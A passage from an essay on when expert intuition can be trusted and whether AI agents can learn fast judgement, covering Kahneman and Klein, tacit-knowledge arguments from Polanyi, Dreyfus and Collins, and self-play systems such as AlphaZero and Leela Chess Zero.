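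Kahneman and Klein say that inconsistency is the only plausible explanation for Goldberg's result. Dawes (1972) had suggested another in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, after finding that linear models with random weights also beat real judges. In the studies Dawes discusses, researchers had coded the cues so that each one rose or fell steadily with the outcome. Almost any weighted sum of such cues may do fairly well. If so, the models succeeded less because of the clinicians' weights than because someone had picked good cues and knew whether each one rose or fell with the outcome. A developer could then get much of the benefit by asking experts which cues to use and how each relates to the outcome, without recording thousands of their judgements.

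### The two conditions

Klein had studied how experts succeed, while Kahneman had studied errors in judgement, and they expected to disagree when they began writing together. Instead, they agreed that intuition can be skilled only if the environment offers valid cues and the person has had adequate opportunity to learn them.

The first condition is that the situation must offer signs of what will happen. A building that is about to collapse very probably gives some sign that a fire commander can recognise. Someone picking stocks probably has no such sign, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Long-term political forecasting seems to be just as difficult. Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think the task itself is impossible,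 and ask who could say how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

The second condition is long practice with quick, clear feedback. By one estimate, a chess master needs 10,000 hours of it. Other skills take far less. A child, for example, learns to tell dogs from cats without seeing thousands of either. Even after hundreds of house fires, firefighters may still be novices in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the steel is unexpectedly damaged.

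However, practice with feedback on results may not be enough. In the learning experiments that Karelaia and Hogarth analysed, telling people how the cues related to the outcome improved their performance, but telling them the outcome after each judgement did not measurably improve it. These experiments averaged about 100 trials, so they don't rule out slow learning over a career. But they suggest that people learn little from a short run of noisy results, and that a goalkeeper might learn less from a season of penalties than from an afternoon with a good coach who explains which cues predict the shot.

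### Confidence and the limits of a skill

Kahneman and Klein agree that experts mostly can't tell which of their intuitions to trust, because skilled and unskilled intuitions both come to mind as a single answer that feels right. For example, in a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the two would cost $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Checking takes a few seconds, yet about half the students at top American universities got the puzzle wrong, as did about 90% at some less selective ones.

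Professionals also answer hard questions by substituting easier ones. Baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn which young players would succeed, but gave too much weight to whether a player looked like an athlete. People's confidence depends largely on how consistent the evidence is, and weak evidence can be very consistent when it is redundant. A developer who gave more weight to the examples that experts felt surest about could therefore be favouring consistent evidence over good judgement.

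Kahneman and Klein think real experts can notice when a situation is strange, which is a different ability from noticing when a judgement comes from a mental shortcut rather than from experience. The fire captain who found the room too hot and too quiet detected a mismatch in his surroundings, but he had no comparable way to tell where his own judgements came from.

Professionals also tend to be skilled at only some of their tasks, a pattern Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. They cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that sorted occupations into two lists by how well experienced people performed. Livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters did well, while stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging whether customers will pay what they owe but much worse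 at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail.

This means that "expert" is too broad a description of whoever supplies an agent's training examples. A fighter pilot might be excellent at judging closing speed but no better than chance at guessing what an unfamiliar enemy intends. A recording of his flights would contain both kinds of judgement, with nothing to distinguish them.

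### When feedback misleads

Even plentiful feedback doesn't help if it is false. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments that teach people the wrong lessons "wicked". His best example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He would check by feeling the patient's tongue. The patient would soon fall ill, because the physician didn't wash his hands between patients and was giving them typhoid.

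His predictions came true because of what he did after making each judgement. He had plenty of practice, and anyone scoring him by results would have rated him highly. An agent that copied him faithfully, including what he did with patients' tongues, would have scored well too. *Is teaching a wicked game*, a blog post about education, quotes a passage in which Hogarth contrasts physicians with weather forecasters. Forecasters get accurate feedback because their forecasts don't affect the weather, whereas a physician acts on a diagnosis and the treatment changes what happens next.

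A goalkeeper facing a penalty gets fairly reliable feedback. Once the taker has struck the ball, the dive can't change its direction, so the keeper finds out every time whether he read the kick correctly. But a security analyst who blocks a connection because it looks hostile may never learn whether it was. If his employer then labels all blocked traffic as attacks and uses the records to test an agent, the agent will score well by repeating his mistakes.

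### What to check before copying an expert

The sceptics' case gives a developer reason to study the environment before studying the expert. One way is to check whether anything in past records predicts the outcomes. If a careful statistical analysis finds nothing, the expert's seniority is a poor reason to think he can do better. He still might, because the records may leave out the cues that matter. The neonatal nurses relied partly on signs that no textbook listed, so an analysis limited to textbook signs would have underrated them.

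Where valid cues exist but experts rarely get to practise or see the results, an agent may learn what the experts couldn't. The developer has to supply the missing feedback, for example by having the agent play against copies of itself. Imitating the experts would be a mistake if it limited the agent to their level.

Copying experts' judgment makes most sense where both conditions hold, but even then the copy removes only random error. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning that if all the judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will also weigh it wrongly. Averaging more judges who share the misconception doesn't correct it.

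Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to beat people clearly at both extremes of validity. Algorithms win when cues are weak because they are consistent, and when cues are nearly perfect, as for an automatic train at an airport, because people's attention occasionally lapses. Kahneman and Klein also accept the field researchers' point that an algorithm needs demanding conditions, including the right list of variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and little chance that changing circumstances will make it obsolete. The last condition is hard to meet in adversarial settings, because an opponent will try to change the circumstances.

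### Does an opponent make cues less valid?

Kahneman and Klein count both poker and warfare as high-validity environments, so having an opponent doesn't by itself rule out skilled intuition. They define validity as a stable relationship between cues and either later events or the outcomes of possible actions. An opponent can easily disrupt some of these relationships but not others. A poker player may fake nervousness, which makes trembling hands an unreliable sign of a bluff, but he can't change how many hearts are in the deck. The best bets therefore still win more money in the long run, even though many of them lose.

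The stock market is competitive too, and Kahneman and Klein put it at the opposite extreme. Traders who discover a cue act on it, which moves the price until the cue no longer predicts anything. The validity of a competitive environment therefore depends on how far the competitors control what the expert is trying to predict. Traders collectively set the price, whereas poker players have no control over the deck. A general has partial control, because he can disguise where he means to attack but still has to move his tanks over ground that will bear them.

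A penalty taker has partial control. Suppose the supporting foot points the right way on 80% of ordinary kicks, and takers learn to place it misleadingly on a fraction $f$ of their kicks, when it points the right way only 20% of the time. A keeper who trusts the foot will then be right with probability

$$0.8(1-f) + 0.2f = 0.8 - 0.6f.$$

Takers do best to fake only some kicks. If they fake half of them, the keeper learns nothing from the foot, but if they fake all of them, he can go the other way and be right 80% of the time. Placing the foot awkwardly probably also reduces the kick's power or accuracy, which would discourage faking and leave the cue with some value.

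Deception and time pressure also make each other worse. The more a penalty taker fakes early cues, the longer the goalkeeper has to wait for one that nobody can fake, such as the ball's flight.

Statistical formulas sometimes cope with deception better than experts. Malingering, in which people fake illness, was among the tasks in the meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues where formulas had their largest advantage over clinicians. This evidence is useful because the patients were trying to fool the clinicians. But patients who fake symptoms usually haven't studied the formula, and those who had might be harder to detect.

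Opponents undermine the second condition at least as much as the first. Poker players often lose after a good bet, and if an opponent folds, they may never see the cards he held. Learning from such feedback takes many hands, and the opponents a player learned from may not play like the next one. Officers get far less practice than that against a real enemy. Warfare may well be a high-validity environment, as Kahneman and Klein hold, but a particular officer may still not have had the chance to become skilled at it.

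People may also forget about the opponent. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that an executive can feel very sure about a new product without considering that a rival may already be ahead. An agent trained on such an executive's decisions would probably also fail to consider rivals.

### What the field researchers object to

Field researchers doubt that we can learn much about places like a fireground from controlled studies of judgement. Goldberg's study is clearly open to this objection because the experimenter chose the cues in advance and presented them as numbers. Much of a fire commander's skill lies in noticing what matters, and nobody had told the captain to listen for an unusually quiet fire.

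Karelaia and Hogarth's data give this objection some support. The average value of $C$ was 0.13 when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, and 0.03 when the experimenter supplied them. In tasks with more than three cues, the judges who found their own were also more accurate (0.62 against 0.46). People therefore seem to pick up valid information that researchers leave out of their models. But the models still outperformed people on average in these tasks, which suggests that people are better at finding cues than at combining them.

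That suggests the expert should report what he sees and a formula should make the judgement from his report. This could work in a hospital, where a nurse has time to rate a baby's colour on a scale, but a goalkeeper has no time to rate what he sees during a penalty taker's run-up. An AI agent in his place has to detect the cues itself, and the studies of clinicians are little help with that because the cues in them were already identified.

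Goldberg's clinicians also judged each fixed profile once, whereas a fire changes while the commander is thinking about it. The sceptics can reply that this ought to make experts worse, since Shanteau listed unchanging material among the things that help experts perform well. That is a fair answer to the assumption that experts do best when conditions are changing. It doesn't show that a formula would do any better, because a formula also depends on new cases resembling old ones.

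The objection that I would expect to matter most for agents is that the clinicians had nothing to do.

Their predictions had no consequences. A commander who sprays water at the smoke and watches its colour is testing his judgement by acting, and he can change course within a minute. A correlation also treats errors in either direction as equally bad, as Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge. Pulling a crew out of a sound building does much less harm than leaving one in a building that is about to fall, so a commander who errs towards caution could have a mediocre correlation and an excellent safety record. The sceptics' best reply is the case of the typhoid physician, who also tested his judgements by acting on them.

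Kahneman and Klein still differ over what to do with an intuition. In the interview, Klein said that people should treat a gut feeling as important information but always evaluate it deliberately. Kahneman said that people have to follow it when they are under time pressure. In a setting as fast as a penalty kick, any checking has to happen beforehand, when someone decides who or what will keep goal.

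They also disagree about checklists. Kahneman thinks people need them most where cues are poor, because a checklist can restrain overconfidence even if it can't prevent every error. Klein is happy for a pilot to use one before take-off but doubts their value in complex and ambiguous situations. He argues that a checklist consists of if-then statements but supplies only the "then", so someone still needs the expertise to judge whether the "if" is true.

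## The tacit-knowledge case: expert skill cannot be written down as rules

Klein objected that someone using a checklist still has to judge whether the "if" is true. The same objection applies to any rule. A manual could tell firefighters to leave a spongy roof, and a second rule could define "spongy", but somebody would still have to judge whether the roof fit the definition. At some point, a person has to make that judgment without another rule. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, argued on these grounds that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge. His best-known remark, from *The Tacit Dimension*, is that "we can know more than we can tell".

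The claim that expert skill cannot be written down as rules could mean that experts can't state their skill, that nobody can program it, or that a machine can't have it. Polanyi, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, and the sociologist Harry Collins each defend a different combination of these claims.

### Polanyi: relying on a cue without looking at it

In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) distinguishes between focal and subsidiary awareness. Someone who uses a stick to feel his way in the dark at first notices the jerks against his palm. With practice, he feels the tip touching things and relies on the jerks without attending to them. He then has focal awareness of what the stick is touching and subsidiary awareness of the jerks. Polanyi thinks all perception and skill have this structure. For example, a hand seems to stay the same size as it moves because we rely on signals from the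 eye muscles and inner ear, which we can't experience directly.

People therefore often can't report what they rely on. They are never conscious of some of it, and some of it stops working when they focus on it, as when a pianist concentrates on his fingers and can't keep playing. In an earlier paper, Polanyi made the stricter claim that insofar as we know something by relying on it, we can't at the same time know it in itself.

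His experimental evidence came from the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon showed signs of expecting a shock when they saw those syllables, but couldn't identify them when asked. This is good evidence that people can learn a cue without being able to name it, but the experimenters knew which syllables they had chosen, so it doesn't show that nobody can name the cue.

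The same is true of Polanyi's bicycle. To stay upright, a cyclist has to turn towards the side he is falling to, along a curve whose radius $r$ depends on his speed $v$ and angle of imbalance $\alpha$:

$$r \propto \frac{v^2}{\alpha}.$$

When a bicycle goes twice as fast, correcting the same imbalance takes a curve four times as wide. Polanyi says that learning this formula won't teach anyone to ride, and he is surely right, because a learner would fall off before finishing the calculation. But a machine might be quick enough. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, mentions cycling on the Moon, where a bicycle would topple slowly enough that a rider might be able to follow the rule. Some skills may therefore be tacit partly because people are too slow to apply the rules. If this is true of some of a goalkeeper's skill, a faster machine could follow rules that he has no time to use.

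Polanyi denied that a computer could reproduce mental processes, because he thought we recognise them through details of behaviour that we can't list. He also said he would refuse to ascribe thought or feeling to a machine even if it reproduced the outward actions perfectly. A developer who only needs an agent to keep the ball out can accept that and still build the agent.

Polanyi's account of teaching gives the developer some encouragement. The Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* quotes him as saying that an apprentice who watches a master picks up rules that the master doesn't know. If a master's visible behaviour carries that much information, a program trained on examples might be able to use it too.

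### The Dreyfus brothers: rules are for beginners

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the applied mathematician Stuart Dreyfus wrote *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980) with US Air Force funding. They drew on flying manuals, earlier chess research and interviews with pilots. Stuart Dreyfus's *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (2004) illustrates a later version of the stages with the example of a driver.

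| Stage | What the driver does |
|---|---|
| Novice | Changes up when the speedometer reaches 10 |
| Advanced beginner | Changes up when the engine sounds as if it is racing |
| Competent | On a bend, decides to attend to speed, works out whether he is going too fast and chooses what to do |
| Proficient | Feels that he is going too fast, then decides whether to brake or ease off |
| Expert | Lifts his foot and brakes by the right amount without deciding to |

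A novice's rules refer to things anyone can recognise, such as a number on a dial, and they fail when circumstances change. For instance, a driver who changes up at a fixed speed will stall on a hill if the change comes too soon. A better rule might refer to the sound of an engine "straining", but learners have to pick up that sound from examples because no list of features captures it. With experience, they meet more situations than anyone could name, so nobody can list a response to each. By one estimate, an expert chess player can distinguish about 100,000 types of position.

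Rules are also easy for an opponent to exploit. A novice chess player might follow the rule of exchanging pieces whenever he captures more value than he loses. His opponent can then sacrifice a valuable piece, knowing that he will take it, and gain a tactical advantage.

The brothers tested whether experts need to calculate by having Julio Kaplan, an international master, play chess at five seconds a move while adding numbers read out at about one per second. He more than held his own in a series of games against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that good fast play doesn't require much conscious calculation. However, the test involved only one player, and comparing his play with and without the sums would have been more informative.

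The experiment also can't show whether Kaplan's brain was following rules unconsciously. Dreyfus and Dreyfus had conceded in 1980 that they had no argument in principle against the brain storing what it learns as abstract rules. They said only that there was no experimental evidence that it does.

They had better evidence that experts may not follow the rules they appear to endorse. In a study they cite, judges setting bail and passing sentence followed published guidelines when they knew they were in an experiment, but in court they relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers. A developer who built an agent from the judges' answers in the experiment would have reproduced the guidelines and missed the judges' reliance on those recommendations.

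Hubert Dreyfus also predicted that no computer would ever beat a chess grandmaster. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, explains that Dreyfus thought grandmasters saw the board as a whole, whereas a program could only work through a tree of possible moves that soon became too large. To beat any human, programs only had to look a little further ahead and estimate how good the resulting positions were. Dreyfus may have been right about how grandmasters play, but a program didn't need to play that way to beat them. A goalkeeping robot can't easily use this method, because nobody can list a penalty taker's possible movements the way they can list legal chess moves.

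### Collins: why some knowledge stays unspoken

Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), argues that Polanyi's term covers three kinds of knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but the expert may be keeping it secret or may not realise what the other person needs to be told. The neonatal nurses' cues were probably mostly of this kind, since the nurses could describe them when asked good questions. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society and includes knowing how to use its language or how to cycle in its traffic.

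Collins thinks people could in principle make relational and somatic tacit knowledge explicit, but not collective tacit knowledge, "as far as we can foresee". In his example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how imperfect a loaf can be requires knowing what people will accept. Similarly, a martial artist could win by hitting his opponent over the head with a baseball bat, but nobody in the sport would count that as a proper move.

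The three accounts therefore rule out different things:

| | Stating the skill | Programming it | A machine's having it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polanyi | Experts often can't, though an observer may find a rule | Impossible for mental processes | Impossible for thought and feeling, even if the behaviour is perfect |
| Dreyfus brothers | Impossible as a complete list of situations and responses | Rules give a beginner's performance, but no proof excludes them | People need emotional involvement to become experts, and computers have none |
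| Collins | Possible in principle, except for collective knowledge | Possible in principle, except for collective knowledge | Machines can do the task, but without our social life they don't *know* how to |

Some philosophers doubt that collective knowledge exists. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) argues that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn by interacting with one another. If so, a machine might acquire the same knowledge through enough interaction with people, without otherwise belonging to a society.

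### From expert systems to stored experiences

Developers tested much of this in the 1980s and 1990s with expert systems, programs that encoded what specialists told interviewers. Getting the knowledge out of the specialists was so hard that developers called it the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Collins thinks the method failed because it described experts from the outside. The programs couldn't identify when an expert would be right to break a rule, and they failed conversational tests designed to expose this. But a program can fail such a test and still diagnose faulty pumps well, so this evidence supports Collins's claim about collective knowledge more than any claim about narrow technical skills.

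Researchers could also turn the recognition-primed decision model into software by storing experiences. In 2001 Warwick and colleagues based a program on a psychological model of memory in which each past decision leaves a separate trace. Each trace records the cues, the action and the outcome as numbers. The program compares a new situation with every trace and weights each trace by the cube of its similarity. A case with a similarity of 0.9 therefore counts almost six times as much as one with 0.5, and the program favours actions that worked in the most similar cases.

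*Extending the Recognition-Primed Decision Model to Support Human-Agent Collaboration* (2005) describes the R-CAST agents that Fan, Yen and colleagues designed to help human teams. Each stored experience contains cues, goals, expectations and a course of action. An agent compares the cues with the current situation and looks for any information it lacks. It then follows the stored course of action as long as events match the stored expectations. If they don't, it reconsiders which experience applies, much as the fire captain did when the room stayed hot and quiet.

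In a real-time simulation that presented human teams with decisions at different rates, the teams performed better at high speed with support from R-CAST agents than without it. This is evidence that stored experience can be useful under time pressure, though the test measured how much the agents helped people, not how well they could act alone.

Sokolowski compared RPDAgent (2003), his simulated commander, with real officers in a military scenario. Its decisions were equivalent to theirs and varied about as much. He didn't claim that the decisions were the best available, so the comparison doesn't show that the program would have won.

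All these programs partly avoid the Dreyfus brothers' objection, because a stored case can guide action without anyone stating a general rule. However, somebody still had to choose the cues and put them in a form the program could compare. A programmer could record a spongy roof as 1 and a solid roof as 0, but a firefighter would have to tell the program which number to use.

### Turning work records into skills

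Language models can read an expert's records without a programmer coding each cue. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a report from a Shanghai company and Tongji University, describes a commercial platform that turns interviews and work records into material for such models. The platform organises each case into context, cues, judgement, action, boundaries and outcome, then extracts rules, exceptions and step-by-step procedures. The approach draws on the critical decision method that Klein's team developed.

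The evaluation used records from 20 randomly selected users of the platform, in fields including accounting, healthcare and emergency management. Three configurations answered the same 177 questions:

| Configuration | Mean score out of 100 | Mean time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 70.63 | 16.2 seconds |
| Model that could search the raw records | 79.75 | 34.0 seconds |
| Model with the extracted rules and procedures | 89.58 | 57.1 seconds |

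In one question, a worker had a road accident on a detour to pick up a child on the way home, and each configuration had to judge whether this might be a workplace injury. The model alone gave general advice, while the configuration with the raw records cited the relevant regulations. The full system also distinguished a mediator's authority from that of the officials who formally decide what counts as a workplace injury.

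The last two configurations drew on the same records, so the gain of almost ten points between them came from how the system organised and used those records. But a language model graded the answers, and correctness made up only 22% of the score. The full system beat both alternatives on 176 of the 177 questions, which could mean that it was consistently better or that the grader favoured well-organised answers. The practitioners didn't answer the questions, so the scores don't show how close any configuration came to an expert. Of 818 extracted items that went through one automated review, only nine had completed human verification.

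The evaluation doesn't test action under time pressure. Its questions were written, and the best configuration took nearly a minute to answer, about as long as the commander at the plastics factory could wait for the smoke to turn white. Most of the knowledge it tests is probably relational in Collins's sense, since practitioners had already written it down or could explain it in an interview.

*Tacit Signal Infrastructure* (Yuan, 2026) proposes future systems that would record the faint signs experts notice before a problem becomes measurable. These systems would collect signs over long periods and ask experts whether the systems' interpretations were meaningful. But the sceptics' findings suggest that experts often feel just as sure of worthless signs as of valid ones, so a developer would need to check the signs against later outcomes as well as the experts' opinions.

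### Networks that learn what nobody has stated

Trained neural networks seem to refute much of the tacit-knowledge case, because they acquire skills that nobody has put into words. Training adjusts a network's internal weights to make its more successful guesses more likely. Collins notes that in games with fully defined rules, such as chess, a network can learn to beat anyone within a day or two by playing millions of games against itself.

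Defenders of tacit knowledge can reply that the networks' success fits their claim about rules, since the networks succeeded without anyone extracting rules from experts. Stuart Dreyfus describes the expert's brain as gradually dividing situations into finer classes that need different responses, which sounds like a network in training.

That is a good reply, but it narrows the claim. A trained network is a program made of numbers and exact instructions for combining them, so in one sense its developers do have the skill in writing, though not as rules a person could read and follow. This matters in adversarial settings because developers can copy the network exactly but can't easily find, by reading it, the weakness that an opponent will exploit.

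Success at chess is also weak evidence of bodily skill. The humanoid goalkeeper described earlier is more relevant because it learned its movements from human examples and rewards. Its success fits Collins's view that somatic knowledge is no barrier in principle, although no penalty taker was trying to mislead it.

It is less clear whether networks can learn what a community knows. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) accept that networks come much closer than earlier programs to taking part in human society, but argue that language models miss what experts say to one another. In 2014 Collins sent some gravitational-wave physicists a professionally written paper by a physics professor that challenged the standard way of detecting the waves. The physicists chose not to study it further, for reasons that included the unfamiliar author and journal and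 the paper's resemblance to crank papers attacking relativity. Collins and Thorne think such judgements come largely from years of conversation among specialists, which a model trained on published text wouldn't have access to.

A developer could supply some of that conversation, and Collins himself suggests that future models might learn from speech and objects somewhat as children do. The argument is also hard to test. ChatGPT failed a trick version of a well-known puzzle in 2023, and later models solved it. Collins and Thorne attributed the improvement to new human writing about the puzzle or corrections by developers, but better reasoning could also have produced it.

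How much this matters depends on the task. Collins and Thorne distinguish actions such as a salute, which someone can perform by repeating the same movement, from actions such as a greeting, which have to change with the social context. Stopping a penalty is more like a salute, because what counts as a save hardly depends on social context. Deciding whether to fire on an unidentified aircraft may also take only seconds, but it depends on how much risk of shooting down an airliner is acceptable, which an agent can't learn by playing against copies of itself.

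## The machine-learning case: agents can learn fast judgement from results

Researchers can train game-playing agents without settling how much experts can explain, provided the task has a clear result. Chess has one because everyone agrees on what counts as a win, and almost everyone agrees on what counts as a save. The researchers give an agent the rules, a signal for winning and a great deal of practice, and it learns fast judgement that nobody described to it. If this worked for every task, developers wouldn't need interviews, lists of cues or recordings of experts.

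Much of the evidence comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. A position typically has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can search every possible sequence. It needs a good initial estimate of which moves are worth considering.

### From copying experts to practising alone

AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo's policy network first learned from 30 million positions in human games played online, until it could predict the expert's move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and no reward before the game ended. After this practice, the copy won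 more than 80% of its games against the original.

AlphaGo's policy network also played well without search. It chose each move in about three milliseconds and won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which simulated 100,000 continuations before each move. The best earlier network, which had learned only from human games, had won 11% against Pachi. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) explains that the aim was to beat the best human players, not just mimic them, and this change of objective probably accounts for much of the gain.

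Human examples still had one use in the full program, which did search. The network trained to predict experts' moves guided the search better than the stronger network trained to win games. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and started from random play. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games for comparison. That network was better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

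### How the AlphaZero loop works

AlphaZero applies the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a single network with two outputs. For any position $s$, it gives a probability $p$ for each legal move and a value $v$, its prediction of the result, where 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. The network's internal weights, $\theta$, start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless. Training then repeats these steps:

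1. The program reaches a position, and the network proposes moves by giving each one a probability.
2. The program searches by simulating lines of play from that position. At each point in a line, it picks the move $a$ with the highest $Q(s,a) + U(s,a)$. Here $Q$ is the average value found so far after that move. The bonus $U$ is proportional to $P(s,a)/(1+N(s,a))$, where $P$ is the network's probability for the move and $N$ is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore favours moves that the network rates highly, that have turned out well or that it has hardly examined.
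3. The program counts how often the search tried each move. These counts give a new set of probabilities, $\pi$, and the program uses them to choose its move.
4. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and records the result, $z$.
5. Training adjusts the weights to bring $p$ closer to $\pi$ and $v$ closer to $z$. The next games use the improved network.

The adjustment in the last step reduces a quantity called the loss:

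$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong result. The second is large when the network gave a low probability to moves that the search favoured. The third keeps the weights small, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular positions.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the search spends 20%, 75% and 5% of its effort on them. The second term is then about 1.12. It would fall to 0.69, its minimum here, if the network's probabilities matched the search's percentages. Training moves the network a small step in that direction for each of millions of positions.

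During training, AlphaGo Zero's search ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. The network learned to give roughly the same answer in a single pass, turning slow calculation into a fast first response. The next search then started from a better first guess, so the same number of simulations produced a better answer for the network to learn from.

The loop also gets around a problem with learning from results. In the experiments that Karelaia and Hogarth analysed, people learned little from being told outcomes, and a game of Go gives only one result for about 150 moves, some of which were probably mistakes by the winner. AlphaZero's search adds a separate correction for each position, much as a coach might. This works only because the program can compute exactly which position each move leads to. A human goalkeeper has no time to try out 1,600 dives before the ball arrives,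 and a robot could simulate them only with a good model of the ball, the taker and its own body.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from judging which positions mattered. DeepMind's learning method worked for chess, shogi and Go with almost the same settings, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The judgement a network learns doesn't transfer between these games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

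### Playing without search

Researchers test how good the first response is by turning the search off. Silver and colleagues did this with AlphaGo Zero, and the network alone scored 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a player 200 points ahead should win about 75% of games. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui scored 3,144 with a search running on 176 graphics processors and five seconds a move, so the network alone should win about 37% of games against it. AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 with its own search on, so the network alone would lose to the full program almost every game.

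In the best-known chess result, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took positions from 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move, estimating the chance of winning after it. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict these 15 billion estimates. The program plays whichever legal move the network rates highest, without working out what might follow.

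On the website Lichess, the program reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people in blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. Against other programs, it rated only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign in lost positions where programs play on, that programs exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. In overwhelmingly winning positions, the program tended to switch between plans without finishing the game, so the team let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves once Stockfish had confirmed that all of them were winning. This doesn't explain how the network got into winning positions, but it means that some moves relied on search.

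A bigger problem for the argument that winning is enough is that this network learned to reproduce Stockfish's calculations, not to win games. Stockfish's evaluation, in turn, descends from a version that used human chess knowledge. The result is good evidence that a network can learn to approximate slow calculation with a fast response, but the machine-learning case also requires that agents can learn to do this from winning alone.

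Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, is better evidence for the other half, because its data come from self-play. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a new network on Leela's self-play games. They tested it in a tournament where the rating of DeepMind's transformer was fixed at 2299, to make the results roughly comparable with those of Ruoss and colleagues.

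| Program | Network's most probable move | Network's value for each possible move | With a search of 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela, older network | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| DeepMind's transformer | – | 2299 | – |
| Leela, Chessformer network | 2374 | 2466 | – |

The first column of ratings is closest to a goalkeeper's situation, because the network runs only once per position. For the second, the program runs the network about 20 to 30 times, once per legal move, which in Leela's case amounts to looking one move ahead. Search still raises the older Leela network's rating by 440 points over the second method, enough to score about 93% against the version without search. AlphaZero's first response was also fairly weak, so a training loop that produces a superhuman program doesn't guarantee superhuman intuition.

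Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (*Beyond Search-Imitation*, 2026) think the evidence doesn't justify calling any of these networks a grandmaster. The ratings come from online blitz or from games between programs, and the only other record is a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100. Nobody has tested the networks in long games. This is a fair objection to calling them grandmasters, but blitz is arguably a better test of fast judgement than long games are.

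A network trained to copy a search learns which moves the search would spend time on, and these aren't always the best moves for a player that can't search. Miłosz and colleagues therefore also had the Chessformer network play itself without search and learn from the results. The best version gained about 17 rating points, give or take eight. This improvement is small and may be partly due to picking the best of many versions. A version trained on chess puzzles instead raised its puzzle score from 93.9% to 96.8% but lost about 258 rating points. Puzzles test critical moments, so evaluating intuition by puzzle scores alone would have favoured the weaker player.

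### Recognition or calculation?

Simon described skilled intuition as recognition. A chess network that answers in one pass could be calculating inside that pass, even though it appears to rely on recognition alone. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for signs of such calculation in Leela's network.

In one of the puzzles, White sacrifices a knight, Black has to capture it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Leela keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues made a slightly altered version of each puzzle in which a different move was best. They ran the network on the altered position, copied the numbers for a single square, and used them to replace that square's numbers in the run on the original position. If this changed the network's answer a lot, the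 square's original numbers must have held something the answer depended on.

The network only had to choose the player's first move, but the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect on that choice. Replacing the numbers for that square midway through the network lowered the odds of the correct first move, on average, by enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Doing the same to the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's square and the altered square, would reduce it only to about 37%. A simple program trained to read the second move from the network's internal numbers was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same method on a network with random weights.

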